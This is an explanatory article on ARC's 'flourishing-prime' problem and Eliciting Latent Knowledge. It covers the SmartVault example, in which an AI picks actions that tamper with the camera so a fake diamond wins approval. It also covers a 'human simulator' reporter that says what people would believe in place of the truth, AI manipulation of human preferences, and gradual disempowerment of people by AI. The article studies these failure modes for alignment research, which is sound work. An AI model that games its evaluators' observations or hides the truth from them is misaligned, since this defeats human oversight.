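# Can people reliably judge whether a predicted future is good? The "flourishing-prime" problem

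## What is "flourishing-prime", and where does the idea come from?

"Flourishing-prime" is a nickname for a future that is bad but very hard for people to tell from a good one. It comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Researchers there were studying a way to steer a very capable AI in which the AI predicts the results of each action it might take, people look at the predictions, and the AI takes the action that leads to the future they like best. The plan only works if people can recognise a good future from a forecast of it. If a bad future looks almost the same as flourishing to them, the AI could follow the plan exactly and still bring it about.

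### The plan: predict, judge, act

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), ARC's first technical report, describes how such a system would work. A machine-learning model, the *predictor*, takes the present situation, *s*, and a possible sequence of actions, *a*, and forecasts what happens next. This forecast is called a *trajectory*, *t* = *f*(*s*, *a*). A *judge*, who may be one person or a group, gives the trajectory a score, *H*(*t*), for how good it is, and the AI carries out the actions that maximize *H*(*f*(*s*, *a*)). Since a capable AI would consider far more actions than anyone could review, another model learns to imitate the judge's scores, and the AI searches for actions that this model scores highly.

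Judging plans by their predicted results is attractive because the judge does not need to understand the actions. A patient who could not follow a knee operation can still say whether the knee works. Christiano and colleagues do not present this as a safe design, though. They note that people could refuse to build systems that pick incomprehensible plans this way, but they worry that such systems may be very effective, in which case somebody will have strong reasons to build one.

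### The diamond and the camera

Their example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. Its sensors and moving parts can work together to stop a thief, but in ways too complicated for the owner to manage, so an AI operates them. For each sequence of actions the AI could take, the predictor forecasts what the owner's camera in the room will show. The owner says whether the forecast video looks good, and the AI picks actions whose video the owner likes.

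The video can show a diamond even when the real one is gone. Some action sequences that end with a diamond on the screen leave the diamond on the pedestal, but others leave a fake, or a camera that no longer shows what is in front of it. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a lay account of the work, gives the simplest example, in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The owner sees a diamond and approves. This can happen even if the AI bears the owner no ill will, because the procedure selects for videos that look good, and a photograph of the diamond is enough to produce one. Making the observations look good regardless of what is really happening is called *sensor tampering*.

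One answer is to add more sensors, including several cameras pointed at one another, and have owners look more carefully. Christiano and colleagues think this is worth doing but do not want to rely on it. It might fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and the owner would have to keep adding equipment to protect the diamond from their own security system. They focus instead on the predictor, which must take account of the photograph somewhere in its calculation to forecast correctly that the screen will still show a diamond after the thief has left. The model therefore already contains the fact that would change the owner's mind. Getting a model to report truthfully the information it contains but its sensors do not show is the task they call *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

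ARC's starting idea was to add a second output to the predictor, a "reporter" that answers questions in plain language, and to train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can see what happened. But two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms. For instance, if the predictor stores what lies at each point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond's position is inside the vault. A "human simulator" works out what a person who had watched the video would believe, and gives that as its answer. The two always agree on the easy cases, but they give different answers in the case of the taped photograph, where the human simulator wrongly reports that the diamond is safe.

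Christiano and colleagues examined a series of training methods that might favour the translator and found that none of them worked in the worst case. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a prize contest in early 2022 that drew 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but according to its *ELK prize results*, most of the proposals explored approaches ARC had already considered.

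### Three ways the judgement can fail

A judge could still approve a bad future even if someone solved ELK and false observations never fooled the owner again, because other things can also go wrong.

The people in a predicted trajectory may have changed. A man looking at a forecast of himself a day ahead can check that he has eaten and has not been shot. Christiano and colleagues point out that he cannot so easily check whether someone has cleverly talked him into a position he would never really endorse. The forecast could accurately show him well and pleased with his new opinion. They call this *subtle manipulation*, which means changing what people come to want or believe in a way they would not recognise as manipulation. Their main example is an advertisement so well chosen that, five years later, the viewer devotes himself to making paperclips.

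A judge may also understand the facts but be unable to tell whether the outcome is good. This can happen even when the forecast is accurate, nobody has tampered with the sensors, and perhaps nobody has manipulated anyone. Christiano and colleagues mention the question of whether an alien form of life is morally valuable, which might require concepts that people do not yet have. A judge scoring a trajectory full of such beings could know a great deal about their bodies and behaviour and still not know whether their spread was good or bad.

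These failures call for different repairs. In the vault, a truthful answer to one question ("is the diamond still there?") corrects the judgement. With manipulation, the judgement depends heavily on who makes it, since the converted man in the forecast is delighted with a future that may appall his present self. A judge who lacks the concepts needs a better understanding, because more true facts or a second opinion from someone equally ignorant would help little. The last two failures can also combine, which is what prompted the nickname. If manipulated people live in a very unfamiliar society, today's judge may be unable to tell whether their contentment came from good conditions or was engineered.

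### How much ELK is supposed to do

ELK aims to uncover hidden but fairly simple facts. The Alignment Research Center sums up ELK's goal as getting models to answer "straightforward" questions honestly. Christiano and colleagues use the term *narrow elicitation* for a stricter version of ELK, limited to questions that already mean something to the person asking and that have an unambiguous right answer for anyone who understood what was happening in the world. This excludes questions about borderline definitions and new concepts. They accept that people might be unable to understand some important events, and so would have no way to ask about them.

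The judge mostly learns from narrow elicitation why things look normal. For example, a forecast might show healthy, happy people going about their day. Christiano and colleagues list other histories that would produce the same footage: the camera could be pointed at a moving picture, or the figures could be automata, actors trained to seem happy, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In each case, somebody had to work hard to keep things looking ordinary. A truthful model should not then answer that these are ordinary people living as usual, although it need not explain what happened instead.

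Two examples show the limit of narrow elicitation. Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls such facts, then "he learned it in school" is clearly false, and narrow elicitation should rule that answer out. Now Alice asks for a random number between 1 and 10, and Bob says "7". Nobody expects an explanation beyond chance. If tiny machines in his head influenced the choice, Christiano and colleagues still accept "randomness" as the answer, because a person who doesn't understand the mechanism can't distinguish a clever plan from noise.

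That is why narrow elicitation covers sensor tampering but not subtle manipulation, which can work through the same influences that people treat as noise. A more ambitious form of ELK might let people know when something they would disapprove of had swayed their decisions, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that the methods they explored could do this.

Narrow elicitation also leaves open the question the judge most wants answered, "How good are the consequences of action A?" Christiano and colleagues place that question well outside its scope. According to an answer to the forum question *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, ELK would bring out the key information about an action's consequences "so that we can decide whether they are good".

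ARC had a reason to think that such a modest tool might still be enough. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to grow wiser, people can leave the hard questions to their future selves. Christiano and colleagues also argue that in a world that is going well, nobody should face borderline cases of whether humans are alive, healthy or happy, so if that is unclear, something has already gone wrong. But the absence of such doubt does not prove that people are safe, and Christiano and colleagues concede that human growth could go badly in a vast number of ways without anything looking obviously wrong.

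### A nickname from a comment thread

ARC announced its report on the forum LessWrong on 14 December 2021. The forum's topic page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* collects the discussion that followed, including "Importance of foresight evaluations within ELK", a post of 6 January 2022 by Jonathan Uesato, whom Christiano and colleagues thank for comments on the report. A *foresight evaluation* is a score that the judge gives to a predicted trajectory before anyone takes the action.

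Uesato argued that because narrow elicitation does not catch subtle manipulation, the judge who looks at the trajectory beforehand has to protect against it. He doubted that realistic futures would be as easy to judge as the paperclip advertisement example, where anyone today can see that a world obsessed with paperclips is a mistake. A world transformed by AI might have bizarre technologies, new ideologies and differently organized societies, and its inhabitants' preferences might look strange too. A judge might well be unable to tell whether these people were happy because things had gone well or because someone had manipulated them.

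One of the report's authors, probably Christiano, agreed in a reply. (The reply refers to "our proposal in the appendices", which narrows the field to three people.) The author wrote that realistic futures are "way too complicated for 2022 humans to judge whether they are ...", and that the paperclip example is very unrealistic in this respect. The author added, "Internally we refer to these undesirable outcomes as 'flourishing-prime'", a name meant "to emphasize that it's very hard to distinguish from flourishing". The group using the name internally was very small, since *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, an appeal for entrants to ARC's contest, describes the organisation as consisting of Christiano and Xu. The "prime" presumably comes from mathematics, where x′ is a variant of x. Christiano and colleagues use the mark the same way in their report, where A′ is a rival to the answer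 A.

The published idea is only that remark rather than a theory, with no worked example of flourishing-prime and no estimate of how common such outcomes would be. Most research on the underlying problem does not use the term and appears under headings such as scalable oversight (how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check for themselves), manipulation, or outer alignment (the search for a goal that people would be happy for an AI to pursue in earnest).

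The claim is also only that people living in 2022 would find flourishing-prime "very hard to distinguish" from real flourishing, not that they would find it impossible. The same reply describes future humans as smarter, and as having learned, with luck, everything that an AI from 2022 knows. A later judge, or a better-informed one now, might therefore easily recognize as a mistake an outcome that counts as flourishing-prime today. Flourishing-prime is thus an undesirable outcome that a particular judge finds very hard to tell from real flourishing.

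The reply did not conclude that the plan was hopeless. Its main disagreement with Uesato was over how much the judge would have to do. The author expected the necessary foresight evaluations to be fairly easy, much like the choices people already make about what to do tomorrow, when they trust tomorrow's self to choose wisely about the day after. On that view, nobody in 2022 has to judge a distant future, so conceding that nobody could does little to weaken the plan. The author added that, even without any worries about AI, becoming the kind of people one would want to defer to is not easy, and was not very confident that humanity would do it well.

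## Why are realistic futures hard for people today to judge?

Even if someone solved ELK, so that the predictor forecasts accurately and truthfully answers any plain question the judge asks, the judge might still be unable to tell whether the predicted future is good. There may be too many facts to look at, or understanding the important ones may require concepts nobody has yet. The people in that future may want things that seem odd today, and it may be unclear how they came to want them. Some of what shaped them may work in ways no human could follow.

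### What the judge still lacks

The owner of the SmartVault only has to ask about the diamond, but no single question is enough to judge a whole society. If a trajectory contains a trillion people, spending one second on each would take about 32,000 years, so the judge has to sample or work from summaries. Sampling finds common problems but misses rare ones. If one person in a million lives in torment, a trillion people include a million victims, yet a judge who examined 10,000 lives at random would have only about a 1% chance of finding one. An honest predictor helps a lot, because the judge can ask it whether anyone is in torment. But somebody has to think of the question first, and people are least likely to think of asking about the harms that would surprise them most.

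Missing concepts are harder to make up for. Christiano and colleagues' main example is alien life whose moral value people cannot yet assess, but they also give a more familiar case, in which an AI knows that viruses cause the flu and works for people who blame miasma, or bad air. Narrow elicitation does not require the AI to teach them about germs. If ten guests fall ill with the flu after a party, the AI should tell them that miasma was present, because they use that word for a pattern that has a real cause. If someone had poisoned the guests, it should not blame miasma.

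Those answers are fair, and these people could use them to tell which of two cities is healthier. But if they saw a forecast in which officials confine people who feel well to their homes for two weeks, they might mistake good public health policy for tyranny. To avoid that mistake, they would need the idea that people without symptoms can spread an infection. A patient teacher could explain this idea to them, but there may be no teacher who has the idea needed to understand the alien life.

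Uesato worried about new ideologies and social arrangements as well as new technology. With ideologies and social arrangements, the judge may be able to see what people do and that they like it. For example, a forecast might show that most people have given up living in families and say they are much happier for it. They may have tried this over several generations and found that it suited them, or somebody who profits from the arrangement may have manipulated them until they wanted nothing else. Their happiness is consistent with both histories, and it may be the only part of the forecast that today's judge can easily understand. Asking the predictor which history is true only works if the manipulation was crude enough for people to recognise it.

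Some causes of harm leave hardly any trace for years. Christiano and colleagues imagine a virus that slightly alters a person's behaviour, with few visible effects at first, but eventually changes their values completely. Nobody has to intend the harm. In another case, people can reason well only in roughly the air they are adapted to. A small change in its composition or pressure does no obvious damage, but their reasoning slowly gets worse. By the time the consequences appear, they are too subtle and too far from present experience for an onlooker to see that anything is wrong. Christiano and colleagues treat this as a general hazard of fast technological change, separate from AI alignment. Judging the forecast is equally difficult whether or not misaligned AI is the cause, because the people in it seem fine.

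### What honest answers would expose

An honest predictor helps the judge much more with a simpler question, whether the people in a forecast are what they seem. Its answers should reveal whether reassuring footage shows moving pictures, automata, actors, or people whose neurons are controlled by a computer. Christiano and colleagues begin their list of such cases with two earlier ones, in which the data never came from the camera or the light detectors have failed. More of the scene is genuine in each successive case, and in the last, the camera works and the people are the right ones, but a computer controls their neurons. Narrow elicitation should still catch this, because neurons under outside control could produce many kinds of behaviour and will produce the usual kind only if someone steers them that way.

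Christiano and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a chair. If someone replaces the chair with an identical one at 7:05, it is plainly false that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That explanation is still false if the person replaces the chair one tiny piece at a time over the next minute, even though people could then argue about whether it is "the same chair". The predictor does not have to settle that argument. It can even attribute the resemblance to chance, or to something beyond human understanding, as long as it does not endorse the ordinary explanation.

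Asking "why?" can also avoid some disputes about words. Suppose an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch. There is no clear answer to whether the result is really a strawberry, but we can still ask whether it grew on a plant. We can ask the same kind of question about the plant and its seed, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. A judge who was unsure whether the beings in a forecast still counted as human could similarly trace their history back to find where it stops being familiar. Christiano and colleagues hope to use much the same method to check that human reflection is working.

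The problem arises at the bottom of the list, because control over someone's neurons can be partial or complete. If a machine in Bob's head produces his answer "Paris", it can make Alice's explanation of that answer false. But she has no explanation for his answer "7", so a machine could produce it without contradicting anything she believes about why he said it. Narrow elicitation should therefore detect the computers if they are answering in Bob's place, but may miss them if they only influence choices for which nobody expected a reason.

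Much of life is probably closer to "7" than to "Paris". People can explain why Bob knows the capital of France, but they can explain much less well why one argument stayed with him and another did not, or why he came to like one friend's politics rather than another's. If he says that an idea "just struck me one day", most listeners don't ask why. Someone who understood him well enough could use a long series of such moments to change what he cares about, without the ordinary account of his behaviour ever becoming clearly false.

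The list also doesn't cover whether the society is a good one. If the predictor rules out every item on it, the judge knows that the people are real and that their own brains are producing what they say, but may still have no idea whether it is good or bad that families have disappeared.

### A test case: *The Age of Em*

Nobody has an honest predictor to test this with. The closest substitute may be a book that describes one strange future at great length, so that readers who argue about whether it is good are picturing much the same thing. *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, is such a book. An "em" is a brain emulation, a working computer model of a particular human brain made from a detailed scan. *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (Baum, 2017), a review in the journal *Futures*, calls the book by far the most detailed description of a world of ems.

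Ems think and feel much as the scanned person did, but their owners or employers can copy them and run them faster. In Fitch's interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson says most ems would have office jobs and live in splendid virtual realities, but could barely afford to exist while working half or more of their waking hours. The era may last only a year or two by the calendar but feel like millennia to them. Ems would soon number in the trillions, many of them copies that do one task and then stop. Hanson expects these copies to take this calmly, since others carry on.

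In a chapter called *Choices*, Hanson says that whether this world is good depends on the criteria. He cites a 2013 study by Bain and colleagues, in which people judging possible futures for 2050 cared mostly about how warm, honest and friendly future people would be, and rather little about pleasure, poverty, freedom or disease. Hanson himself leans towards the ems. According to the book's website, ems reject many values "we hold dear", but "to most ems, it seems good to be an em". In the book, Hanson asks readers who dislike the prospect to try first to see it as its typical residents would.

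Reviewers came to different conclusions, and some of the disagreement is about facts that an honest predictor could settle. Hanson expects humans who own part of the em economy to keep substantial wealth, while the rest are likely to starve. Baum thinks this is too optimistic, since ems so much cleverer than humans could trick or threaten the owners out of their property, and humans would probably die out or scrape by. He finds Hanson's support for the transition "tenuous at best" and possibly dangerous. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), disputes Hanson's assumption that people will find ems hard to modify beyond a few tweaks. He expects employers to dose em workers with the equivalent of powerful stimulants and perhaps take control of their brains' reward centres.

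It would not settle all of Alexander's objections to the em world. In his reply on Overcoming Bias, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson noted that Alexander's review accepts nearly all the book's claims within its main focus. Alexander grants that a world where everyone is happy working eighteen hours a day is hard to argue against on utilitarian grounds. But the people in *Brave New World* also have enough to eat and plenty of work, and he asks whether people may defend their own values to the end even while admitting that they are "provincial and arbitrary". He does not resolve this disagreement about values.

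Alexander's example also bears on the worry about unfamiliar preferences. In Hanson's scenario, employers copy people who already like work and hardly anyone copies the rest, so nobody has to brainwash the ems into liking it. A reader knows exactly where the ems' contentment comes from but can still be unsure how much it should count in the scenario's favour. Uesato's judge cannot tell how people came to want what they want, and the em case suggests that finding out would not always help the judge evaluate the future.

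The sharpest disagreement is between Hanson and the economist Bryan Caplan, who asked him to score some outcomes. In Econlib's *Robin’s answers to my three questions* (2016), Hanson gives 2 out of 10 to a future in which humans continue without AI until they die out naturally. He gives 5 to reaching the em era, and 4.9 if biological humans go extinct a year after that. Caplan replies that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened and that no number of ems could make up for it. They disagree about how bad extinction would be rather than how likely it is, since Caplan isn't predicting it and says he is not even slightly worried that robots will wipe out mankind.

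Caplan and Hanson disagree partly about whether an em is somebody. In another post, Econlib (2016), Caplan complains that the book tacitly treats ems as being as human as "you or me". He thinks a really agnostic author would have given biological humans about half the space, and he puts their actual share at about 2%. Hanson answers that Caplan's horror makes sense only to people who think consciousness or moral value depends on having the right kind of atoms. Their dispute is very close to the question about alien life. More detail about how ems spend their days would not settle whether an em is somebody. If Caplan and Hanson agreed on that, it is hard to say how much they would still disagree, since Caplan might still care especially about his own species.

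Caplan and Hanson also disagreed about what the score meant. Caplan took the drop from 5 to 4.9 as a sign that Hanson thought extinction a minor cost. Hanson replied that even this drop is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge, as he believes it is. A plan that chooses actions by *H*(*t*) would have the same problem once it combined scores from several judges.

Everyday words such as "poor" also make futures hard to judge. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a milder review, says it would be wrong to call most ems poor because they seem comfortable enough. One could equally measure them as richer than people today but with high living costs, and the reviewer doubts that any objective unit of value would show either description to be false.

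These reactions are reasonable support for the claim that someone can know the facts about a future and still be unable to decide whether it is good. They are weaker support for the claim that good and bad futures look alike. The few bloggers and academics who chose to review an unusual book are not a representative sample, and Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand, so readers had good reason to dispute the facts as well. Caplan does not seem to find the future he condemns hard to judge. If he and Hanson simply want different things, neither has overlooked something. Alexander's uncertainty is closer to what ARC had in mind, because he can describe what is attractive and what is horrible about the em world but does not know how to weigh them.

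Ems ought to be one of the easier cases, though. They are copies of human minds, with human moods and ambitions, and Hanson deliberately applied ordinary social science to them. People today would have much less basis for judging a future full of minds designed from scratch.

### How far the difficulty reaches

The strangeness of the em world does not show that next week is hard to judge, because over a day or so a person meets few new facts, needs few new concepts, and mostly keeps wanting the same things. Judges may also use different standards for near and distant events. Caplan is sure that Hanson would be horrified to watch robots kill everyone he knows, and cannot see how this fits with Hanson's calm about extinction in the abstract. Hanson interprets the 2013 study as showing that people think about the far future abstractly and, when they do, emphasize whatever makes them look moral.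 If that is right, a judge's opinion of the year 2050 is partly a display of good character, which is less likely to be true of their opinion about tomorrow.

Shortening the forecast helps less with hidden causes. A virus that slowly changes someone's values could infect them within the next 24 hours, but a forecast of that period would look fine because the changes would appear later. People can judge what tomorrow will be like for them much more easily than how tomorrow's events will eventually change them.

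The more a society changes, the harder its future is to judge, even if little time passes. An em running at a thousand times human speed experiences about 2.7 years in one calendar day. According to Slate Star Codex, Hanson thinks the em economy might double every year, month, week or even day. At the faster rates, next week's society could be as unfamiliar to a judge as one generations away would normally be.

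## Which bad outcomes could pass for flourishing?

Flourishing-prime is more dangerous than a future too strange to assess, because a judge can refuse to approve the strange future, while flourishing-prime looks good enough to approve. Philosophers and AI researchers have described four kinds of future that might qualify as flourishing-prime. In all four, the forecast is accurate, the sensors work, and the judge sees rich and apparently contented inhabitants. They differ in what the judge would need to know to reject them, and in whether anyone could find it out.

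### A rich society with nobody in it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an extremely advanced society in which no being is conscious or has welfare that matters morally. He calls it "a Disneyland with no children". It would produce economic miracles, but nobody would be there to benefit from them. Such a future could arise without anyone planning it. Bostrom worries that consciousness may not be the most productive way to get work done, in which case competition could favour systems without it.

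A judge who saw only halls full of computers would probably ask whether anything there was conscious. The forecast would be more misleading if the society had grown out of brain emulations, like Hanson's ems, that employers had gradually edited to make them better workers. The edited ems might still joke with each other and say they love their jobs. Their behavior might not change even if one of the edits ended their inner experience.

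The judge needs to know whether these beings feel anything, and even an honest predictor might be unable to tell. To forecast what an em will do, the predictor has to model how the em processes information, but it may not need to represent whether that processing feels like anything. If it doesn't, ELK would have no knowledge of this to elicit. With a correct theory of consciousness, the judge could ask whether the ems have the features it requires. Without one, interviewing the ems would not help, since they would claim to be conscious either way. Waiting to ask those who had lived through this future would not work either, because if the ems felt nothing, nobody would have experienced it.

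Some philosophers would reject parts of this story. Functionalists think a mind is conscious because of how its parts work together, so anything that works exactly like a happy person is a happy person. They can accept that a society of unfeeling tools is possible, but not that an exact working copy of a joyful community could lack the joy. They could still worry about the edited ems, because two systems can behave alike but work differently inside. Illusionists, such as Keith Frankish, deny that experience has the special inner quality people usually think it has. They need some other account of which beings matter, and it might depend on features that the predictor could report. Other people think knowledge or achievement can be valuable even if nobody feels anything, in which case Bostrom's society might not be worthless.

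### People who want only what they can get

*Sour Grapes* (1983), by the social theorist Jon Elster, describes *adaptive preferences*, wants that people have unconsciously adjusted to fit what is available to them. His example is the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and so decides that they are sour. Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from deliberate efforts to want less, such as those of the Stoics. They can form without a manipulator, although somebody could produce a similar result on purpose, for example with a well-chosen advertisement.

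In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry region of southern India who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme began working with them, they apparently felt no anger about their conditions, since they knew no other way of living. Someone who judged their lives only by asking whether they felt wronged would have missed the problem.

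Contentment is poor evidence that a society is good when people adapt well to bad conditions. Suppose that 95% of people would be content in a good society, but 90% would also be content in a bad one. If a judge initially thinks the two are equally likely, learning that a randomly chosen inhabitant is content should raise the judge's probability that the society is good from 50% to only about 51%. Interviewing thousands more people would help only if the judge already knew how much contentment to expect in each kind of society.

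It would be more useful to know what these people would want if they had other options and understood them. Elster suggests a way to tell adaptation from learning. Someone who came to prefer the country only because they were stuck there will tend to change their mind once they can move back to the city, while someone who has tried both and learned they like the country better will not. The judge can therefore learn a good deal from people who have lived under both arrangements, and an honest predictor could forecast what would happen if the options changed.

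This test may fail if the inhabitants never wanted anything else. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) suggests that people might engineer their own preferences, and their children's, so that they are highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. Such people might consider every alternative and still prefer what they have.

Nussbaum proposes checking people's condition against a list of things everyone should be able to do or be, such as living to a normal age, being healthy, thinking for themselves and taking part in politics. The list would have picked out the women without clean water, and the judge could ask a predictor many of the same questions. It is harder to apply to a society of ems, who have no bodies to keep healthy.

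People who think a good life consists of getting what you want may object to the whole approach. Everybody adapts their preferences to some extent. Most adults no longer want to be astronauts, and few of us think that losing this wish did them serious harm. To call a preference adaptive in the bad sense, a judge must already think the person's condition is bad, and a contented monk could fairly challenge the judge's right to decide that. This objection is weak against malnutrition, which harms people whether or not they mind it, but it has more force when the only evidence against a way of life is that outsiders would not choose it.

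### Comfortable people with no say

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which people slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system staging a takeover. It argues that all three serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. A state funded by oil revenue depends less on its citizens and tends to be less responsive to them. If AI does most of the work, other states could end up in the same position.

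In the extreme version of disempowerment, people struggle to afford food and energy in an economy that no longer exists for their benefit, and any judge would notice that something is wrong. The milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, could pass for flourishing. People stay rich, perhaps because they own shares or receive a basic income, but their part in economic decisions shrinks towards zero. Crime falls and public services improve. There is plenty of entertainment, and patient AI systems act as friends, advisers and romantic partners. Elections continue, but politicians depend on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

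Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work and reach more people with it, but their cultures have little influence within modern states. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the cultural side of the scenario is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would be much less able to change direction if harmful ideas or habits began to spread.

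One forecast can easily hide this loss of influence, because influence depends on what would happen if people wanted something different. If the inhabitants are content and never try to change anything, the trajectory looks the same whether or not they could. The judge can test for this by asking the predictor for another trajectory in which, say, most citizens vote to close half the data centres. If the data centres stay open, voting doesn't give the citizens control over them.

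People could find some evidence of lost influence without a predictor. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend unsupervised, and how much popular culture people still create. Lost influence is probably the easiest of the four problems to detect, although Kulveit and colleagues point out that there are few outside standards for measuring how well a whole society serves human interests.

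How bad the loss would be is more open to dispute. One worry is that the comfort would not last. Once the state and the economy could run without people, competition might direct land and energy to more profitable uses. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to human extinction. That is a prediction about events, so a longer forecast could confirm or refute it. It may be wrong, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress.

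Kulveit and colleagues also think it would be an enormous loss for humanity if people could no longer direct resources towards their own ends, even if living standards never fell. This is a claim about what matters, so no forecast could settle it. Someone who cares only about how people's lives feel can reasonably reject it, and might add that an ordinary voter already has hardly any influence over society.

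### A wonderful world that could have been far better

Most judges would immediately approve the "common-sense utopia" that Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*. In it, a hundred billion people are very happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and neither animals nor digital beings suffer much. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a single moral error could still deprive such a world of most of its possible value, perhaps without making any of its inhabitants unhappy.

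Often no choice about the future is safe on every reasonable moral view. Suppose people own digital beings that enjoy their lives and want to do their work. Owning them might still be wrong in itself, or the beings might be much worse off than they could have been. But if they get full voting rights and multiply quickly, they will soon outvote humans, which would be a disaster if human values are especially important. Theories of wellbeing create a similar problem. If future people fill the world with blissful machines that have no friendships or freedom, they may have lost almost everything that matters. But if only pleasant experience matters and they choose rich lives full of effort and friendship, they have wasted resources that could have produced far more of it.

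Some historical evidence suggests that people can overlook large moral errors. Most societies since the invention of farming have practised slavery, subjugated women or punished people with great cruelty, and often even the victims did not see that this was wrong. Today, farms keep tens of billions of animals in misery each year. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Someone in 1800 who saw a forecast of a modern city might notice only the abundance of food and miss the animal suffering involved in producing it.

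Moorhouse and MacAskill show how one error can do so much damage with a toy model in which a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A future with the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 has an average of 0.78, but a product of only about 0.02. With *N* factors, the expected value is 2^(−*N*), or about 0.03 when there are five. One future in a thousand then scores 0.48 or more, and by the same arithmetic only about 1.5% of futures score even half that. These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. A single bad score would matter much less if the factors were added instead of multiplied, and would happen less often if a wise society tended to get them all right together.

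Moorhouse and MacAskill also define "value" on a scale where extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1. Any other future scores *p* if it is as good as a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. If common-sense utopia scores below 0.5, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. They admit that this is not intuitively obvious.

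Moorhouse and MacAskill reach their conclusion by asking which moral theories would give common-sense utopia a high score. If value grows with the number of flourishing lives, this utopia scores badly, because it occupies one solar system and people could affect about 20 billion galaxies. Putting a ceiling on value makes scale matter less, but it can make a theory very sensitive to small amounts of suffering. Suppose a theory counts good and bad things separately, with equal limits on each, and one solar system of good things is enough to get halfway to the upper limit. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars would then lose at least half its value if one star system's worth of what it contained was bad, an amount no judge would find by sampling. Some theories with a low ceiling avoid this by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find them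 implausible, partly because a tiny shift in the balance can turn a future as bad as extinction into a nearly perfect one.

Moorhouse gives the best reply to treating all this as flourishing-prime. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he says that scoring futures as fractions of the best one can make a future with a tiny score sound barren, even though its joy and freedom would be entirely real and could far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far. A judge who approves common-sense utopia has therefore approved a good future but missed a better one. That mistake could be very serious if the choice is permanent, but it is different from mistaking a bad future for a good one. The moral errors that have victims, such as digital beings whose suffering nobody counts, fit the definition of flourishing-prime much better.

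The plan still requires the judge to rank good futures, which moral uncertainty makes difficult. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who gives equal credence to three theories and must choose between two options. The cautious option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with a 5% chance each of a near-best future and extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

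To combine the theories, this person has to put the theories' scores on a common scale. If extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1 on every theory, the cautious option is much better, and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction. This is because one theory gives the worst future a score of −10,000, which outweighs all the other scores. A method based on how widely each theory's scores vary makes the options about equally attractive, and comparing the theories in pairs strongly favours the ambitious one. The person's moral beliefs and the forecasts are the same each time, so an accurate predictor would not help them choose.

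An honest predictor could supply the missing information for only some of the four futures:

| Future | What the judge sees | What is wrong | What would reveal it | Who could know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is conscious | Busy, cheerful inhabitants | Nobody benefits | Whether they feel anything | Someone with a correct theory of consciousness, or perhaps nobody |
| Adapted wants | People satisfied with their lives | Satisfaction hides poor conditions | What they would want if they had other options | People who have tried both, or an honest predictor |
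| Lost influence | Wealth, safety and elections | People cannot change course | What happens when they try to | An honest predictor, and to some extent statisticians |
| One moral error | Common-sense utopia | Overlooked victims or lost potential | Who the victims are, or a better moral theory | A predictor for some victims, wiser judges for the rest |

### If nobody can tell, what makes it worse?

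A future could be worse than flourishing even if people today couldn't tell the two apart. A doctor in 1850 could not have distinguished clean water from water carrying cholera if they looked, smelled and tasted the same. The contaminated water was still much worse to drink, and a later doctor with a microscope could have explained why. People today may be similarly unable to see what makes a predicted future worse. Calling it worse may seem odd, though, if nobody could ever tell the difference, even with better knowledge and tools.

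The plan can fail even if a wiser judge could easily tell a bad future from a flourishing one. Suppose the judge whose scores the AI uses gives a flourishing future 90 points and a bad one 91. The AI will bring about the bad one, even though the wiser judge would have given it 10.

A judge who knew every relevant fact and had every concept needed to understand it could easily recognise lost influence, and would know what people with adapted wants would choose under other conditions. Two such judges might still disagree about how much contentment counts, as the reviewers of *The Age of Em* disagreed about its contented workers. It would then be unclear whether either judge had mistaken a bad future for a good one.

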